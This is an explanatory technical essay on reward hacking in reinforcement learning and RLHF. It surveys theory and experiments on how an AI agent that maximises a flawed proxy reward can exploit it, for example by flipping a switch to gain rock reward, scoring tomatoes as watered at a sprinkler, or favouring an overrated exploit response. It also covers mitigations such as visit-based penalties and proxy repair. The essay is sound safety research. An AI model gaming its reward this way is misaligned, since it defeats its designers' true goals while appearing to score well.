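*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a proxy to improve on the present state of affairs, however little information the proxy carries about the true reward. It also concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the same proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

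### What a low test error guarantees

In practice, designers usually have a test error instead of an angle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements of a language model's responses, and then train the language model to score well on it. The test error is the reward model's average distance from the true reward on responses like those in its training data. The language model's responses change as it trains, so they may soon differ from the ones used to calculate the test error.

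*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has low error but the policy trained on it has high regret. The paper proves that, for any given data distribution, a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error, however small, some data distributions allow a mismatch.

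Suppose every possible response makes up at least one in 10,000 of the data, and the average error in the learned reward is one millionth. Then the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 for any response, so the response with the highest learned reward is at most 0.02 worse than the best. The average error needed for such a guarantee depends on how rare the rarest response is, and a language model can write so many different responses that most of them have almost no chance of appearing in the data.

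Suppose all responses have a true reward of 0.5 except one, which has a true reward of 0 and makes up 0.01% of the data. A reward model that gives this response a 1 and scores every other response correctly has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the worthless response.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's learned and true returns by a coverage factor times the square root of the mean squared error. The factor is 1 if the policy's responses are distributed like the training data, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare there. In the example, the square root of the error is 0.01. A policy that always gives the worthless response has a factor of 100, so the bound is 1, which equals the gap. A policy that gives this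 response one time in a hundred has a factor of about 1.4, so its gap is at most about 0.014.

This suggests keeping the policy near the data. RLHF usually does this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Fluri and colleagues prove that such penalties don't remove the mismatch in general, and the example shows why. If the original model gives the worthless response one time in 10,000, it makes up about 1.5 percent of responses after training with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 69 percent with a weight of 0.05. The safe weight depends on how rare and how large the error is, which can't be determined from the test error.

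Rare but very large errors in the proxy can make the penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls slowly as their size grows. Suppose the original model has a chance of about 1 in t² of writing a response whose score is too high by t. If t is a million, a policy that gives such responses one time in 10,000 gains 100 points of proxy return at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. Its other responses are unchanged, so its true return barely changes.

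Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true return without limit if the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

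### Errors that help

Developers often measure ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model gives the higher score to the response people prefer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated a separate reward model as the true reward. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. Ignoring mistakes about responses that score below the policy's current average usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gain, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

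The starting policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with top scores on its benchmark often failed to improve a language model when the two were built from different base models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

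Some errors in a proxy even help training. Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward, change the probability of a response in proportion to how common it already is. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 40 percent, and every other response has a reward of −1. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the first update pushes the mediocre response up more than 30 times as hard as the best one. Training on the true reward can then stall at the mediocre response for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 avoids this delay.

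That proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward, because it ranks a mix of the best response and the bad ones above the mediocre response. Training on it still reaches the best response sooner than training on the true reward does. Training a softmax policy, the kind a language model uses, therefore doesn't always follow the steepest path through the polytope, and a proxy's effect depends on where training starts as well as on the proxy's angle to the true reward.

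## Is there a looser condition that a useful proxy can meet?

Almost every proxy a designer would write is hackable over the set of all policies, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't distinguish good proxies from bad ones. A cleaning reward with one weight slightly off is hackable, and so is one that rewards the robot for spreading dirt. The strict definition counts any reversal in how two policies rank, however little true return is lost and however unlikely training is to find those policies. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this definition as too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward can meet it.

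Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, but they defend it as a starting point for theory and sketch two looser ones for others to develop. In the approximate version, a reversal counts only if the two policies differ in true return by more than some threshold ε. The probabilistic version depends on how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order and how likely optimisation is to reach them.

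These versions can lead to very different conclusions about the same pair. In the two-state world, the worst change that R′ favors lowers true return under R by 1.75, half the whole range, so the pair fails the approximate test unless ε is at least 1.75. But R′ reverses the order of only one of the six pairs of deterministic policies, "stay put" and "switch", and an agent moving toward "go to 1" may never come near either. The probabilistic test looks like the better guide to what will happen, though it requires someone to supply the probabilities, which depend on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and luck.

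### Small errors give small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a tolerant definition for errors in an agent's model of its environment, which can be adapted to rewards. Two rewards are hackable beyond a tolerance ε if some policy π scores more than ε higher than another policy π′ under one reward and more than ε lower under the other. Setting ε = 0 gives the strict definition.

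Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than δ for any state and action.

1. As in the proof for STARC distances, the two returns of any single policy differ by at most δ/(1−γ).
2. If π beats π′ by more than ε under one reward and loses by more than ε under the other, the two margins add up to more than 2ε.
3. The same sum equals the gap between π's two returns plus the gap between π′'s two returns. Each gap is at most δ/(1−γ).
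4. So ε must be less than δ/(1−γ).

If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies' returns is therefore at most δ/(1−γ) under at least one of the rewards. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can range from 0 to 100, so the bound is one percent of that range.

The bound can't be improved. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.51 under the true reward and 0.50 under the proxy, and another gives 0.50 and 0.51. Always taking the first action then beats always taking the second by exactly 1 under the true reward and loses by exactly 1 under the proxy. When the two margins are unequal, a reversal can lose more true return than the tolerance suggests. The margins can add up to 2, so a change that gains almost nothing on the proxy can lose almost 2 points of true return.

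For errors in transition probabilities, the guarantee described earlier is one case of what the world-model paper calls a safe horizon. An agent's effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps it plans ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability for any state and action. Then no two policies swap places by more than ε on both sides, as long as the effective horizon is at most

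H = ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With a tolerance of 1, an error of 0.01 in the transition model allows a horizon H of 11, whereas the same error in the reward allows 100. A reward error changes the reward by at most δ on the step where it occurs, but a transition error puts the agent in the wrong state, which can change every later reward. Cutting the error a hundredfold raises the horizon to 10,000 for reward errors but only to 101 for model errors. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule, which is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

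Both results require a small error everywhere, so they aren't useful for real proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time until cars wait forever on a ramp. That one situation makes δ so large that the guarantee is vacuous, even if ordinary driving never leads to it.

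### Agreement under ordinary behaviour

The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues requires the proxy and the true reward to agree only on the states and actions that a reference (or base) policy visits. The correlation r between the two rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, must be positive.

Learned rewards should usually meet this condition, because people train them on samples of an existing policy's behaviour. If the learned reward predicts well on similar samples, it will correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour.

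Suppose a language model gives one of three responses: a good one, a poor one, or an exploit that the proxy overrates. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The reference policy gives the good response 50 percent of the time, the poor one 49 percent and the exploit 1 percent. Under this policy, the correlation between the true and proxy rewards is 0.92. But the policy that maximizes the proxy reward always gives the exploit. Its true return is 0, below the reference policy's 0.5, so the proxy is hackable in their sense.

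The definition comes with a bound on how much harm a new policy can do:

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · ((proxy gain)/σ′ − √(1−r²) · √χ²)

Gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The last term measures how far the new policy's visits have moved. If p and q are the shares of visits that the new policy and the reference policy give to a state-action pair, χ² is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all pairs. (Returns here carry a factor of 1−γ, so that the shares add up to 1.)

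The proof is short:

1. Standardise both rewards by subtracting their average under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z′ for the proxy.
2. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is Z′ − rZ. Under the reference policy it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
3. Moving the visits from q to p changes that average by the sum of (p − q)(Z′ − rZ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change to √(1−r²) · √χ².
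4. The new average is also the standardised proxy gain minus r times the standardised true gain. Rearranging gives the bound.

The table applies the bound to the three responses.

| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always the good response | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 92% good, 8% exploit | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
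| Always the exploit | 2 | 99 | −0.01 | 0 |

Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the right-hand side, which means training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². In the example, the mix in the third row scores highest. With the penalty, the policy still uses the exploit, but rarely enough that it easily beats the reference policy.

### Why the penalty is on visits

The usual penalty in RLHF differs in two ways. It uses the KL divergence, and it compares action probabilities instead of visit counts.

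KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something than the old one. For the policy that always gives the exploit, KL is ln 100, or about 4.6, while χ² is 99. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why models trained with a KL penalty can still drift into nonsense text.

Comparing two policies' action probabilities can miss large differences in outcomes, because small differences in probability add up over many steps. Suppose one action moves an agent permanently into a bad state, and the discount rate is 0.99. A reference policy that takes this action one time in 10,000 spends about 1 percent of its discounted time in the bad state. A policy that takes it one time in 100 has action probabilities within one percentage point of the reference policy's, but spends about half its discounted time there.

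Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in their blood glucose simulator, where the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. One policy differed from the reference policy only in tending to give slightly less insulin at each step, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that however a designer scales a penalty on action probabilities, whether it uses KL, χ² or another measure in the same family, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy after the penalty but has a lower true return.

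A chatbot that gives one response per prompt takes only one step, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ once a language model acts over many turns or uses tools.

### How the penalty did in tests

Visit counts are hard to calculate in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and use its output to estimate the distance. They tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, in RLHF with a large reward model standing in for the true reward, and in a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot is at the grid's sprinkler, the proxy scores every tomato as watered.

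In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on it without a penalty gave a lower true return than the reference policy's. The table gives median true returns over five runs, using the χ² version of both penalties.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
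| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, the penalty on visits recovered about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it recovered only 11 percent. Agents trained with the penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators.

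These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because each one is the result for the best strength the researchers tried, as measured by true return. A designer who could measure true return would hardly need a proxy. The theory recommends a strength of σ′√(1−r²), but r is also unknown. Estimating r is at least easier than estimating the projected angle required for the stopping rule, since experts would only have to judge behaviour that the reference policy already produces.

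Copying the reference policy makes the bound's right-hand side exactly 0, so maximising it can't end in hacking, but it may not lead to improvement either. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both returns but the bound never rises above 0, and another where maximising the bound leads to the true optimum. A designer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the method will help.

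### When no penalty strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked whether a penalty on visits could pick out the right policy even in principle. In each of four small grid environments, they trained three policies: a safe policy in a version of the environment without the exploit, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then looked for a penalty strength λ that would rank the good policy above the other two.

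Let J be a policy's proxy return and D the distance between its visits and the safe policy's. The good policy beats the safe one only if λ is less than (J_good − J_safe)/D_good. If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the good one is, the good policy beats it only if λ is greater than (J_hack − J_good)/(D_hack − D_good). If the hacking policy is no further away but has the higher proxy return, the good policy can't beat it at any λ.

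Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the safe policy, 12 for the good one and 30 for the hacking one, and the good and hacking policies are at distances 1 and 5 from the safe one. For the good policy to score highest, the penalty weight λ has to be below 2 to beat the safe policy and above 4.5 to beat the hacking one. No λ satisfies both, and any penalty large enough to rule out the hacking policy also makes the good policy score below the safe one.

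The table shows the share of ten runs in which some λ worked. The softmax policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated return, and the greedy ones take the best action except for the 5 percent of the time when they choose at random.

| Environment | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
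| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for each diamond it delivers and loses 1 for each rock, but a switch raises the reward for rocks to 10. Flipping the switch and delivering rocks yields so much more reward than delivering diamonds that no strength worked in any run.

This doesn't contradict the bound, which guarantees only a policy no worse than the reference policy. The test also compares just three policies. Training with the penalty might find a fourth that is better than the safe policy but worse than the good one, as it did in the traffic simulator. But the test shows that a safe policy can be the wrong choice of reference when the best behaviour looks very different from it.

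Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs some initial data free of hacking but no reference policy. The agent learns from that data to predict rewards and returns. When a later reward differs sharply from the prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current predictions and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. If the predictions are within ε of the true return for both copies, the copy trained with an accepted experience is at most 2ε worse than the other in true return.

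In the four grids and three simulated-robot tasks, the method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Much of this may be due to the initial data, since a simpler version that kept training on a reward model fitted to that data, without ever updating the model, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The method fails if the flaw is already present in the initial data. For example, an agent that had learned that hitting targets in CoastRunners is good would have no reason to avoid circling the lagoon.

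### Repairing the proxy instead

The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrects the proxy instead of restraining the agent with a penalty. In each round, people compare the agent with a reference policy, the program uses their comparisons to refit the correction, and the agent trains again.

Many corrections fit any set of comparisons, so the program is designed to favour small ones. Where the original proxy matches people's preferences, the program pushes the correction towards zero. Where the two conflict, it lowers the reward for the behaviour people rejected instead of raising it for the behaviour they preferred. This suits the common flaw of a proxy giving too much reward for something. Without these measures, the tomato robot learned to overvalue the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered and didn't look for the others.

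The proof that the agent ends up doing at least as well as the reference policy takes three steps, which apply once the agent's policy has stopped changing:

1. The agent's policy is optimal under the repaired proxy, so every run of it has zero regret under that proxy, and no run of the reference policy can have less.
2. People have compared every run of one policy with every run of the other, and the repaired proxy agrees with all their answers.
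3. So every run of the agent's policy has no more true regret than any run of the reference policy, and the same must hold on average.

The assumptions are strong, since people must make no mistakes, compare all pairs of runs, and judge them by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people judge whole runs this way. They prove that if the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the average regret of a variant with extra exploration falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Their experiments didn't use that variant.

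They tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with simulated answers that included random mistakes. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. After two rounds, the method beat every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. The alternatives included training on the original proxy with the best of the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The penalty limited agents' performance with the reference policies used here, some of which had learned from only a handful of demonstrations.

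In the glucose simulator, an agent trained on the repaired proxy for much longer than the agents in the repair rounds eventually got worse. The correction can also stop too soon. If people prefer the agent's choice to the reference policy's and the proxy also scores it higher, the method makes no further correction, even if an option that neither policy tries is better than both. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a random network, the method didn't reach near-optimal behaviour in the tomato grid, so the proxy has to contain some information about the goal.

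The two approaches need opposite kinds of reference policy. A penalty needs a good one that at least occasionally does everything the improved policy will do. If the reference policy never takes some action in a state, χ² is infinite for any policy that does. A good reference policy also strengthens the guarantee, because when it is close to the true optimum, so is any policy with a positive bound.

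The reference policy used to repair a proxy mainly has to behave differently from the agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced theirs with a randomly initialised policy, and the results barely changed. But with a random reference policy, the guarantee is only that the agent will do at least as well as random behaviour.
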